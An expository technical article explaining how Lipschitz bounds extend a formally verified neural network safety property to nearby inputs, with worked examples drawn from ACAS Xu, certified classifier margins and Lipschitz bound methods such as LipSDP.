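# Extending a verified safety property to nearby inputs with Lipschitz bounds

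## Networks, safe outputs and Lipschitz constants

Neural network verification proves mathematically, rather than by testing examples, that a trained network never gives an unacceptable output for any input in a stated range. The proof covers only that range, but networks in use also receive inputs that nobody planned for, so researchers have looked for ways to extend existing proofs to nearby inputs with little extra computation. One way uses a Lipschitz bound, which is a proven limit on how much the network's output can change for a given change in its input. If every output on the verified range is far enough from the unacceptable ones, the bound guarantees that inputs close enough to the range are also safe.

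### Networks and safety properties

A feed-forward neural network is a chain of simple calculations called layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as sensor readings or the brightness values in an image. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a fixed table of numbers (a weight matrix W), adds a fixed list (the biases B), and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. In most of the work on verification that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). If V is the list coming out of one layer, the next layer computes

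V′ = ReLU(W V + B).

Training sets the numbers in W and B. After training they stay fixed, and the network is a function f from inputs to outputs. The ReLUs make f hard to analyse. Without them, the whole chain would reduce to one matrix multiplication and one addition. Each ReLU either passes its value on or zeroes it, and each combination of these states gives a different linear formula, so f consists of many flat pieces joined at creases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

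*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) defines a safety property using a set of inputs D_in and a set of acceptable outputs D_out. The property holds if the network's output f(x) is in D_out for every x in D_in. Once a verifier has proved this, D_in is the verified region. D_out is the safe set, and all other outputs make up the unsafe region. The proof's usefulness depends on how well an engineer chooses both sets.

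The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One version looks up its decisions in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks, under 3 megabytes in total, as a possible replacement. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, and the two speeds. It scores five possible advisories and selects the one with the lowest score: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

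*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten properties for these networks. One concerns an intruder coming head-on. Its input region contains every situation in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying towards the drone on a nearly opposite heading, with the drone's speed at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. For all of these inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks on which they tested it.

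### How a verifier reaches a verdict

The head-on region contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot cover them all. Many verifiers instead pass the whole region through the network, layer by layer. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, keeps only the lowest and highest value each number in a layer could have, and uses these to work out the lowest and highest values in the next layer.

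A small example from Cheng and Yan shows what this costs in precision. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1.1. The first layer computes

n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), n₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂), n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the second computes n₄ = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃). Interval arithmetic puts n₁ and n₂ between 0 and 3.1 and n₃ at 0 or above, so n₄ can be at most 2 × 3.1 + 2 × 3.1 − 0 = 12.4. The true maximum is 6.2. The trouble is that n₁ reaches 3.1 only when x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = −1, and at that point n₂ is zero. Likewise n₂ reaches 3.1 only where n₁ is zero. The intervals carry no record that both values depend on the same two inputs, so the calculation adds two maxima that never occur together.

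Such a calculation produces an output enclosure, a set that contains every output the network can give on the region and usually many that it cannot. If the enclosure fits inside the safe set, the true outputs do too. If part of the enclosure lies outside the safe set, the check is inconclusive, because that part may contain only outputs that never occur. The algorithm in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) therefore has three possible results for a region: hold, violated and unknown.

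The usual response to "unknown" is to cut the region into pieces and try again. Wei and Liu illustrate this with a network whose single input runs from −5 to 3 and whose output should stay between −2 and 12. Interval arithmetic over the whole range gives an enclosure from 0 to 13, which exceeds the upper limit by 1. After a cut at −1, the two pieces give enclosures from 2 to 10 and from 0 to 5, so the property holds. Smaller pieces help because more of the ReLUs stay in one state throughout a piece and therefore act as linear functions there. However, the number of pieces can grow very quickly.

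A verifier is sound if everything it declares safe is safe. Methods built on enclosures are sound in principle, since they err only by including too much. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample, meaning an actual input whose output is unsafe. A program that computes one enclosure and stops is sound but incomplete. Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, is both sound and complete, at least in exact arithmetic. It treats the network and the negated property as a system of equations and inequalities and searches for an input that satisfies all of them. When a ReLU repeatedly holds up the search, Reluplex tries both of its states in turn. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property.

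Soundness matters more than completeness. An incomplete verifier sometimes gives its user no answer, but an unsound one can certify a dangerous controller, and any argument that extends its proof to further inputs inherits the error. The field's annual competition therefore penalizes wrong verdicts heavily. A correct verdict earns 10 points, no verdict earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Because verifiers have bugs, the competition also includes a set of problems called SoundnessBench, some of which contain counterexamples that standard search methods have difficulty finding. If a verifier declares one of those problems safe, the mistake reveals a fault in the verifier.

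### Inputs outside the checked region

The proof doesn't cover the head-on encounter if the intruder is 1,801 feet away instead of 1,800. We can't rely on the common-sense expectation that the networks will behave much the same at both distances, because they are functions with 2³⁰⁰ potential pieces.

In use, a network's layers can receive values outside the range recorded from its data set. Cheng and Yan worked with a one-tenth-scale test vehicle steered by a network that turns each camera image into the next point to drive towards. To verify the network's later layers, they set the input region to span the lowest and highest values those layers had received over the complete data set, plus a buffer. When they drove the vehicle around the track and monitored it, some images still produced values beyond the recorded limits.

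Wei and Liu argue against verifying a region large enough to contain every possible input. For a network that detects objects in a video stream, the region would have to include every image the camera might record. They argue that such a region may cover essentially the whole input space and that verifying it is computationally intractable. They propose instead verifying a small region around the current input and repeating the check as the input changes, but they note that existing verifiers are too slow for this.

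The slowness has a theoretical cause. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm avoids explosive running times in the worst case. Their tool, Reluplex, was slow even on the small ACAS Xu networks. One property, about a distant and much slower intruder, took 394,517 seconds over the 41 networks for which they could prove it, an average of more than two and a half hours per network. Reluplex ran out of time on the other four networks.

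Verifiers have become much faster since then. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of its 186 ACAS Xu problems, some of which had originally taken days. Image classifiers remain difficult. Ladner and colleagues report a trial in which the competition's winning verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks on six classifiers, all trained with methods meant to make their robustness provable. It ran out of time on 2,994 checks, including 14.33% of those for one network. They call complete verification a "major computational bottleneck". Most of the checks did finish, so offline verification of networks this size is feasible. But a method that can take nearly 17 minutes is too slow for a vehicle that needs an answer about an unfamiliar image before the next one arrives.

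### Distance and the Lipschitz constant

Saying that an input lies "just outside" a region requires a way to measure distance. A norm is a rule that assigns a size to a change, and two norms are common in this field. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. The largest-change norm, written ℓ∞, is the size of the biggest change in any single number.

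The two norms can give very different sizes for the same change when there are many inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Changing every number by 0.01 is a change of size 0.01 under the largest-change norm and about 3.9 under the Euclidean norm. A guarantee that holds "within distance 1" therefore means little unless the norm is specified. Inputs in different units also need to be put on comparable scales before a single distance makes sense. The ACAS Xu inputs, for example, mix feet, radians and feet per second.

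With distances in place, the central definition is short. A function f satisfies the Lipschitz condition with the number L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖.

A network f is Lipschitz if, for some number L, its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of f. Any larger number also works, and a number that has been proved to work is a Lipschitz bound. Papers often call every valid L "a Lipschitz constant", but the distinction matters because a bound ten times larger than the constant is still valid and gives a guarantee ten times weaker.

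For a function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope on its graph. Take a tiny network with two ReLUs:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 3).

Its graph is flat for x below 0, rises with slope 1 between 0 and 3, and rises with slope 3 after that. The global Lipschitz constant, which covers all inputs, is 3. The local constant for inputs between 0 and 3 is 1. This smaller constant supports a stronger guarantee, but only for pairs of inputs that both lie in that range, and it is too small for inputs above 3.

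Some functions have local Lipschitz constants but no global one. The graph of x² gets steeper without limit, so no single L works everywhere, although L = 6 works between −3 and 3. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that every feed-forward network built from standard layers has a global constant, except those with attention layers, the characteristic component of language models. Training does not provide the constant's value, and finding it exactly for a network of useful size takes so much computation that people mostly work with bounds.

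The constant also depends on the norms. The general definition in Luo's *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025) allows different norms for inputs and outputs, and each pairing can give a different constant for the same function. The constant of a single layer is easy enough to calculate by hand, using the rules in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018). Under the largest-change norm, the constant of a weight matrix is the largest sum of absolute values along any row. Under the Euclidean norm, it is the matrix's largest singular value, also called the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1 under either norm, so it never enlarges a change.

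The first layer of Cheng and Yan's small example has rows (1, −2), (−2, 1) and (1, −1). Its largest absolute row sum is 3. For example, if neither input changes by more than 0.1, then x₁ − 2x₂ changes by at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The matrix's spectral norm is √11, or about 3.32, the most it can multiply the Euclidean length of an input change. A change that raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by equal amounts reaches this maximum.

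Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first used layer norms of this sort to explain why a barely visible change to an image can greatly change a network's output. Each layer may amplify the change, and these amplifications multiply. They cautioned that although a small enough product of the norms rules out such images, a large one does not prove that they exist.

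## The proof that carries a verified result to nearby inputs

A verifier has proved a property for every input in D_in, and an engineer wants the same guarantee for a further set of inputs, Δ_in. Cheng and Yan give a test (Proposition 3) that avoids running the verifier again. It reuses the output enclosure from the old proof and a Lipschitz bound L that holds for all inputs. The only new quantity is κ, a distance such that every new input lies within κ of some verified input.

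The proposition is that if every output within distance Lκ of the enclosure is in the safe set, then the property also holds for the new inputs.

To prove it, take any new input x₁. By the choice of κ, some verified input x₂ satisfies ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ κ. The Lipschitz condition then gives

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ Lκ.

Because x₂ is in the verified region, f(x₂) is in the enclosure. So f(x₁) lies within Lκ of a point in the enclosure, and we assumed that all such outputs are safe. The argument works for any function with a known Lipschitz bound, so it doesn't depend on ReLUs or the number of layers.

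### Widening the enclosure

Cheng and Yan's example uses a network with two inputs and one output. The verified region is the square where both inputs lie between 1 and 2. The output enclosure runs from 1 to 8, the safe set runs from −10 to 10, and L is 100. The new inputs form a frame around the square, 0.01 wide on each side. The frame's outer corners are farthest from the square. For example, (2.01, 2.01) is √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.0141, from the nearest verified input, (2, 2). Cheng and Yan round κ up to 0.02, so the output can move by at most 100 × 0.02 = 2. Widening the enclosure by 2 at each end gives −1 to 10, which just fits in the safe set.

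Running the calculation backwards is often more convenient, because an engineer can compute the extension radius once and compare every later set of new inputs with it. The top of the enclosure is 2 below the upper limit and the bottom is 11 above the lower limit, so the output gap is the smaller of the two, 2. Dividing by L gives an extension radius of 2/100 = 0.02. The corners are 0.0141 away, so they fall within this radius.

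Inputs at a distance of exactly 0.02 are also safe in this example, but only because the safe set includes the value 10. If the output had to stay strictly below 10, the distance would have to stay strictly below 0.02.

κ must reach the farthest new input. The frame touches the square, so the shortest distance between the two sets is zero, and a test that used zero would approve any frame, however wide. Wei and Liu prove that if both sets are polytopes (shapes with flat sides, such as boxes), the farthest new input is always at a corner. Finding κ then takes one small optimization per corner. This is manageable for a box with five inputs, which has 32 corners, but the number doubles with every extra input. If both sets are boxes, κ can be computed more quickly by measuring how far the new range overshoots the old one for each input, then taking the norm of the list of overshoots. In the example,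 the list is (0.01, 0.01).

The proposition is useful because it covers infinitely many inputs at once, before any of them has occurred. For a single new input, it is hardly worth using, because anyone can run the network and check whether the output is safe.

### Linear limits on the outputs

Wei and Liu work out the gap for safe sets defined by linear constraints. For example, their human-motion predictor must keep each predicted velocity under one limit and the change between consecutive predictions under another. Each constraint has the form c·y ≤ d, where y is the list of outputs, c is a list of weights, and c·y is the weighted sum of the outputs. The slack, d − c·y, is the amount by which the output satisfies the constraint.

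When y moves by a distance r, c·y can change by at most r‖c‖*. Here ‖c‖* is the dual norm of c, the largest value of c·v over all changes v of size 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If distance is instead measured by the largest change in any coordinate, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of c's entries.

Now take a new input x′ and a verified input x within κ of it. Then

c·f(x′) = c·f(x) + c·(f(x′) − f(x)) ≤ c·f(x) + ‖c‖* L κ.

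The right-hand side stays at or below d as long as κ ≤ (d − c·f(x)) / (‖c‖* L). We don't know the smallest slack that the network's true outputs leave, but the enclosure contains all of them, so the smallest slack in the enclosure is a safe substitute. With several constraints c₁, c₂ and so on, the condition in Wei and Liu's Lemma 3.1 is

κ ≤ the minimum, over all constraints j and all y in the enclosure, of (dⱼ − cⱼ·y) / (‖cⱼ‖* L).

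The slack divided by the dual norm is the distance from y to the constraint's boundary, so the lemma is Proposition 3 with an explicit formula for the gap. Wei and Liu point out that computing the gap this way takes no extra time, since the verifier already compares the enclosure with each constraint.

The notation has two small problems. First, the paper doesn't specify which norm ‖cⱼᵀ‖ uses, and the proof needs the dual norm. If c = (1, 1) and both outputs rise by 0.1, the output change has size 0.1 under the largest-change norm, but c·y rises by 0.2. The dual norm of c is 2, which gives the correct bound of 0.2. The largest-change norm of c is 1, which gives only 0.1. Second, the main text defines the safe set with a strict inequality, c·y < d, but the lemma allows equality. For example, if f(x) = x on the inputs from 0 to 1 and outputs must be strictly below 2, the lemma permits κ = 1,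 which lets in the input 2 and its forbidden output 2. The appendix defines the safe set with ≤, which makes the lemma correct.

Wei and Liu illustrate the lemma with the one-input network whose input range had to be cut at −1. On the piece from −5 to −1, the output enclosure runs from 2 to 10 and the limits are −2 and 12, so the smaller gap is 2. They give L as 2, so the radius is 1. If the input range later extends to −6, the widened enclosure runs from 0 to 12 and the property still holds. Cutting a region into pieces therefore helps with extension as well as verification, because smaller enclosures leave more room within the limits. Each piece has its own radius, and a new input is safe if it lies within the radius of any one piece.

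Using a single L for all outputs can make the radius much smaller than necessary. Suppose that one output changes by up to 100 per unit of input change and is 50 below its limit, while another changes by up to 1 and is 1 below its limit. Under the largest-change norm, L is 100 and the gap is 1, so the radius is 0.01. This calculation combines the first output's rate of change with the second output's slack. If Lⱼ is a Lipschitz bound for the single number cⱼ·f(x), the same proof gives a radius equal to the smallest value of slack divided by Lⱼ. In this example, the radius is the smaller of 50/100 and 1/1, which is 0.5, fifty times as large. The Lipschitz constant of cⱼ·f never exceeds ‖cⱼ‖* L, so with good bounds, using a separate Lⱼ for each output never gives a smaller radius.

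One way to get Lⱼ is to add the weighted sum to the network as a final layer and bound the enlarged network. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) describes a method that directly produces Lipschitz estimates for chosen inputs and outputs. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) explains that an added layer can also combine the whole property into a single output that is positive exactly when the property holds. The gap is then the smallest value of that output over the verified region. This is convenient, but it can lose the gain from separate constants. If the new output is the smaller of the two slacks in the example, its minimum is 1 and it can change by 100 per unit, so the radius falls back to 0.01. Dividing each slack by its own Lⱼ before combining them avoids this loss.

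### The score margin of a classifier

A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. The verified region can be a single image. Running the network on that image gives the exact output, so an enclosure is unnecessary. The gap depends on the score margin M, which is the highest score minus the second highest.

Let the output change by a vector v. The difference between the winner's score and a rival's changes by at most |v_winner| + |v_rival|, which is at most √2 times the Euclidean length of v. The worst case lowers the winner and raises the rival by equal amounts. If the input moves by a Euclidean distance r, the length of v is at most Lr, so the winner cannot change while √2 L r is less than M. The radius is therefore

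M / (√2 L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this formula and built a training method on it. The factor √2 is the dual norm from Lemma 3.1, applied to the weights 1 and −1 in the constraint "rival minus winner is at most zero". Under the largest-change norm the factor is 2, because one score can fall by Lr while the other rises by Lr. Brau and colleagues show that for any p-norm the factor is the q-th root of 2, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The p-norm of a change is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its entries' absolute values. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, write the same factor in a different form.

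No formula that uses only M and L can guarantee a larger radius. Suppose a classifier has one input x and the two scores x and −x. Moving x by 1 changes the output by (1, −1), so L = √2. At x = −1, the second class wins by 2, and the formula gives a radius of 2/(√2 × √2) = 1. At x = 0, exactly 1 away, the scores tie, and a program that settles ties in favour of the class listed first would switch its answer. Zhang and colleagues accordingly guarantee the prediction only for changes strictly smaller than the radius. Brau and colleagues also include changes equal to the radius, so their guarantee can fail at exactly that distance if the scores tie.

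A tied output has a margin of zero, so it should get no guarantee at any positive distance. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that an existing certifier by Leino and colleagues approved any output whose scores were all equal, whatever the distance. Someone who knew the network's weights could search for an input that made every score zero, and the certifier would approve it. Tobler and colleagues confirmed the fault on networks for three standard image collections.

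A large margin certifies only a small radius if L is large. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one image for two classifiers. For an ordinary network, it starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or about 100. The other network has a constant of at most 1 and a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

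Using a separate constant for each pair of classes also helps here. In their second proposition, Tsuzuku and colleagues treat the last layer separately, since it computes the score of each class i from its own row of weights, wᵢ. If L_sub bounds the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer, the difference between the scores of classes i and j has the Lipschitz bound L_sub ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖. The radius is the smallest result of dividing the winner's lead over each rival by the bound for that pair. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses the same kind of minimum as a training target. Tobler and colleagues wrote the check as a program and used Dafny, a code-verification tool, to confirm the proof.

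In a three-class example, using the differences between rows raises the radius from 0.27 to 2. Let the last layer's matrix have rows (3, 0), (3, 1) and (−3, 0), let L_sub be 1, and let the layer receive (2, −2). The scores are 6, 4 and −6, so the first class wins with a margin of 2. The matrix has a spectral norm of about 5.23, so the simple formula gives a radius of 2/(√2 × 5.23), or about 0.27. But the first two rows differ only by (0, 1), so the lead of 2 over the second class can shrink by at most 1 per unit of input change. The lead of 12 over the third class can shrink by at most 6 per unit. Dividing each lead by the most it can shrink per unit gives 2 in both cases, so the radius is 2.

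The class that limits the radius isn't always the one with the second-highest score. If the last layer instead receives (0.5, −2), the first class leads the second by 2 and the third by 3. The ratios are now 2 and 0.5, so the third class sets the limit even though it has the lowest score. A program that checked only the class with the second-highest score would compute a radius four times too large.

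The same reasoning applies when the verified result covers a region instead of a single point. If a verifier proves that the margin is at least m for every image within distance ε of an original image, the prediction is stable for every image at a distance less than ε + m/(√2 L) from that original.

### Unsafe regions made of several polytopes

Lemma 3.1 requires the safe set to be a single polytope. In the head-on property for ACAS Xu, the unsafe set is a polytope instead, and the safe set is everything outside it. An output is unsafe if "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, which means four inequalities all hold, one for each of the other advisories.

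The output gap is then the shortest distance between the enclosure and the unsafe polytope. To find it, one minimizes ‖y − u‖ over y in the enclosure and u in the polytope. If the enclosure is also a polytope, this is a convex optimization problem, which standard solvers handle well. With the largest-change norm, it is a linear program. If the unsafe region is a union of polytopes, one solves the problem for each polytope and keeps the smallest distance.

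The Euclidean gap depends on whether the inequalities that define unsafe outputs are joined by "and" or by "or". For example, suppose a network's output on the verified region is the single point (3, 4). If an output is unsafe when y₁ ≤ 0 or y₂ ≤ 0, the gap is 3, the distance to the nearer boundary. If an output is unsafe only when both inequalities hold, the nearest unsafe point is (0, 0) and the gap is 5. Using 3 would still be valid, but it would make the radius 40% smaller.

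The same argument works with a separate Lipschitz constant Lⱼ for each inequality. To enter a polytope, an output must satisfy all of its inequalities, and it cannot satisfy inequality j until the input has moved at least the output's current shortfall on that inequality divided by Lⱼ. The radius for one polytope is therefore at least the largest of these ratios. For a union of polytopes, the radius is at least the smallest of the individual polytopes' bounds.

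If the verifier has split the region into pieces, their output enclosures have to stay separate, with one distance calculation for every pair of enclosure and unsafe polytope. Suppose again that outputs are unsafe when both numbers are zero or less, and that two pieces have outputs near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both pieces are safe, but a single convex enclosure around them contains (0, 0), which is unsafe, so the gap between the enclosure and the unsafe set is zero.

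### Conditions that the proof depends on

The proof is short, but its assumptions are easy to overlook. A local Lipschitz bound is enough only if its neighbourhood contains both the old input and the new one. The function f must be the one the verifier analysed, with the same weights and exact arithmetic. Each of the other assumptions needs an example.

**A verdict alone is not enough to extend a result to nearby inputs.** Many verifiers return only a verdict. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes a convention in which "UNSAT" means that no counterexample exists and the property holds, while "SAT" comes with a counterexample. Let f(x) = x, with inputs from 0 to 1. The verdict is UNSAT whether the output must stay at or below 1 or at or below 100. In the first case, the gap between the largest output and the limit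 is zero, and the input 1.001 is already unsafe. In the second, inputs up to 100 are safe. A user can bound the gap by making every limit stricter by m and running the verifier again. If the property still holds, the gap is at least m. Trying different values of m narrows down the gap, but each value requires a full verification run.

κ and L must use the same norm for inputs, and L and the gap must use the same norm for outputs. The 224 by 224 colour image used earlier has 150,528 values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose f adds up the changes to all these values and divides by √150,528. Under the Euclidean norm, this function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so if the original output is 0 and outputs must stay below 1, the extension radius is 1. Raising every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, makes a change of Euclidean length √150,528/255, about 1.52, and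 the output rises to 1.52, which is over the limit. Comparing the per-value change of 1/255 with the radius of 1 would wrongly suggest that the new image is safe. For an image of this size, a Euclidean radius of 1 guarantees safety only for uniform changes of less than 1/388 per value.

**The output must not jump.** Brau and colleagues note that a class label cannot be a Lipschitz function of the input unless it never changes. If the classes are numbered 0 and 1 and the label switches at x = 0, the inputs −0.001 and 0 differ by 0.001 but their labels differ by 1, so L would have to be at least 1,000. Closer pairs would require still larger values, without limit. This is why the classifier formula uses scores. Software that processes the network's output can also introduce a jump. In Cheng and Yan's test vehicle, the network produces a number between 0 and 1, which the software multiplies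 by 224 and rounds down to get a pixel position. A change from just under 0.5 to 0.5 moves the target from pixel 111 to pixel 112. A one-pixel change may be harmless, but the proof applies only if the safe set refers to the number before the conversion, or if the gap allows for the jump.

**The unsafe region must not change with the input.** Wei and Liu assume for this method that the required outputs stay fixed when the inputs change. Suppose a controller commands a speed of 2 whatever its input x, so its Lipschitz constant L is 0. If the speed limit is 3 − x, because x measures how close the vehicle is to an obstacle, the command breaks the limit once x exceeds 1. Applying the proof to the difference between the limit and the output fixes this. If the limit changes by at most K per unit of input, that difference changes by at most L + K per unit, and the radius becomes the smallest difference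 in the verified region divided by L + K. For a verified region from 0 to 0.5, the smallest difference is 0.5 and L + K is 1, so the radius is 0.5, which extends the region to x = 1.

An engineer can make the same mistake with ACAS Xu by extending the head-on property so far that its ban on "clear of conflict" covers encounters where that is the right advice. The proof would still be correct, but it would show that the network never gives the right advice in those encounters.

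**The safe set has to describe the hazard.** The head-on property rules out one advisory and permits the other four. A network that always turned towards the intruder would satisfy it, and a Lipschitz bound would extend that proof to a wider range of encounters. The proof depends only on the sets it is given, so extending it cannot correct a poor specification.

The classifier version has a similar limit. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, and that a model can be "confidently wrong" throughout the certified neighbourhood. If a classifier with L = 1 mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign with a score margin of 3, the formula gives a radius of about 2.1, and every image within that distance gets the same wrong label. Certified accuracy partly accounts for this by counting only test images that the classifier labels correctly, but a vehicle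 on the road has no correct label to check its prediction against.

### When the check fails

Cheng and Yan call their propositions "sufficient conditions", so a failed check means "not proved", which is a long way from "unsafe".

The earlier network with two ReLUs, f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 3), shows that an input can fail the check and still be safe. Suppose a verifier has checked the inputs from 1 to 2, where the outputs also run from 1 to 2, and the safe set runs from 0 to 3. The gap between the outputs and the edge of the safe set is 1 and the global Lipschitz constant is 3, so the proof extends by 1/3 on each side. The input 0.5 fails the check, but its output is 0.5, which is safe. Every input up to 3 is safe, including all negative inputs, whose output is 0. The check misses the safe inputs beyond the extended range because it allows for a slope of 3 everywhere, upwards or downwards.

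In this example the enclosure and the constant are both exact. In practice, a loose enclosure shrinks the gap and a loose bound enlarges L, so the check fails more often. A user can then tighten either one or verify the new inputs directly. Wei and Liu's algorithm recomputes the enclosure for any piece that fails. Cheng and Yan also have a method that needs no Lipschitz bound and examines only the first two layers. If the second layer's values on the enlarged region stay inside that layer's old enclosure, the rest of the original proof still applies.

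## Computed bounds for the whole input space

If L is below the true Lipschitz constant, the extension radius is too large and can include unsafe inputs. The methods in this section compute a proven upper bound on the constant over all inputs. They use the weight matrices and the steepness of the activation function, and ignore the biases. An engineer can run one of them once after training and use the result for every verified region.

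Most of these methods use the Euclidean norm for both inputs and outputs. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) explains how to convert a Euclidean bound to other norms. If none of n inputs changes by more than r, the Euclidean length of the change is at most √n × r, so multiplying the Euclidean bound by √n gives a bound for the norm that measures the largest change to any single input. For MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, that factor is 28.

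### The product of the layers' norms

The simplest bound is the one that Szegedy and colleagues used, the product of the layers' spectral norms:

L = ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_last‖

It needs only one norm per layer, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) calls it arguably the most popular bound for large networks.

Power iteration is the usual algorithm for computing the spectral norm of a matrix W. It starts with a vector v of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose Wᵀ, scales the result back to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of Wv is the estimate of the norm. Because W can't stretch any vector by a factor greater than its spectral norm, every estimate is either exact or too low.

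For example, the first layer of Cheng and Yan's small network has rows (1, −2), (−2, 1) and (1, −1), and its spectral norm is √11, or about 3.3166. Starting from (1, 0), power iteration gives estimates of 2.449, then 3.304, then 3.3165. Starting from (1, 1), it gives 1 at every step, because WᵀW maps (1, 1) to itself. A random starting vector will almost certainly avoid this problem, but that still doesn't prove that the estimate is close enough to the true norm.

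Small errors also accumulate across layers. If the estimate for each of 20 layers is 1% too low, the product is 18% too low and the extension radius is 22% too large.

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries. The Frobenius norm is easy to compute and never smaller than the spectral norm, because its square is the sum of the squares of all the singular values, including the largest. Replacing W with WᵀW squares every singular value, so the largest one makes up a larger share of the sum. After k such replacements, the 2ᵏ-th root of the Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the original spectral norm. For the same matrix, the successive bounds are 3.464, 3.323 and 3.3167, all above the true value.

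In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) therefore considers the approach from above the appropriate one for certification. A program that uses this approach must also account for its own rounding errors.

### Why the product is too large

Even with exact norms, the product is usually much larger than the Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues call it "overly pessimistic". A network with two hidden neurons shows one of the causes:

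f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This is the absolute value of x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, 1). Each has a spectral norm of √2, so the product of the norms is 2.

Syed and Hu trace this kind of looseness to the activation function. The product is valid for any activation with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, including the absolute value. If we replace the two ReLUs with absolute values, the network becomes |x| + |−x| = 2|x|, whose constant is 2. To get a smaller bound for the original network, a method has to use a property that ReLU has but the absolute value doesn't, such as never decreasing.

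### LipSDP

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, uses both the lower and upper limits on an activation's slope. For ReLU, a straight line between any two points on the graph has a slope between 0 and 1. The same limits hold for tanh and the sigmoid, although Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) note in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. Using 1 for the sigmoid is still valid, but it loosens the bound by another factor of four for each hidden layer.

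To see how the limits help, compare two inputs that differ by d. Let Δᵢ be the resulting change in the number that enters hidden neuron i, and δᵢ the change in the number that leaves it. The slope limits place δᵢ between 0 and Δᵢ, so δᵢ and Δᵢ − δᵢ cannot have opposite signs, and

δᵢ(Δᵢ − δᵢ) ≥ 0.

For a network with one hidden layer, Δ = W₁d and the output changes by W₂δ. We want a number ρ for which ‖W₂δ‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖², because √ρ is then a Lipschitz bound. LipSDP gives each neuron a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for values that satisfy

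ρ‖d‖² − ‖W₂δ‖² − 2 Σ λᵢ δᵢ(Δᵢ − δᵢ) ≥ 0

for every d and every δ, including combinations that the network can't produce. For changes that do occur in the network, the sum is never negative, so ρ‖d‖² is at least ‖W₂δ‖².

Every term in this condition is quadratic in d and δ, which allows us to write it as a matrix inequality. Let T be the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. The condition is M(ρ, T) ⪯ 0, where M has the two block rows

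[ −ρI, W₁ᵀT ] and [ TW₁, −2T + W₂ᵀW₂ ],

and "⪯ 0" means that vᵀMv is never positive for any vector v. The entries of M are linear in ρ and the multipliers, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimization problem that standard solvers can solve to its global minimum.

For the two-neuron network, set both multipliers to 1, so that T is the identity matrix, and set ρ to 1. The numbers entering the neurons change by d and −d, and the left-hand side of the condition becomes

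d² − (δ₁ + δ₂)² − 2δ₁(d − δ₁) − 2δ₂(−d − δ₂) = (d − δ₁ + δ₂)².

A square is never negative, so LipSDP proves a bound of 1, which is the true constant. The norm product was twice as large.

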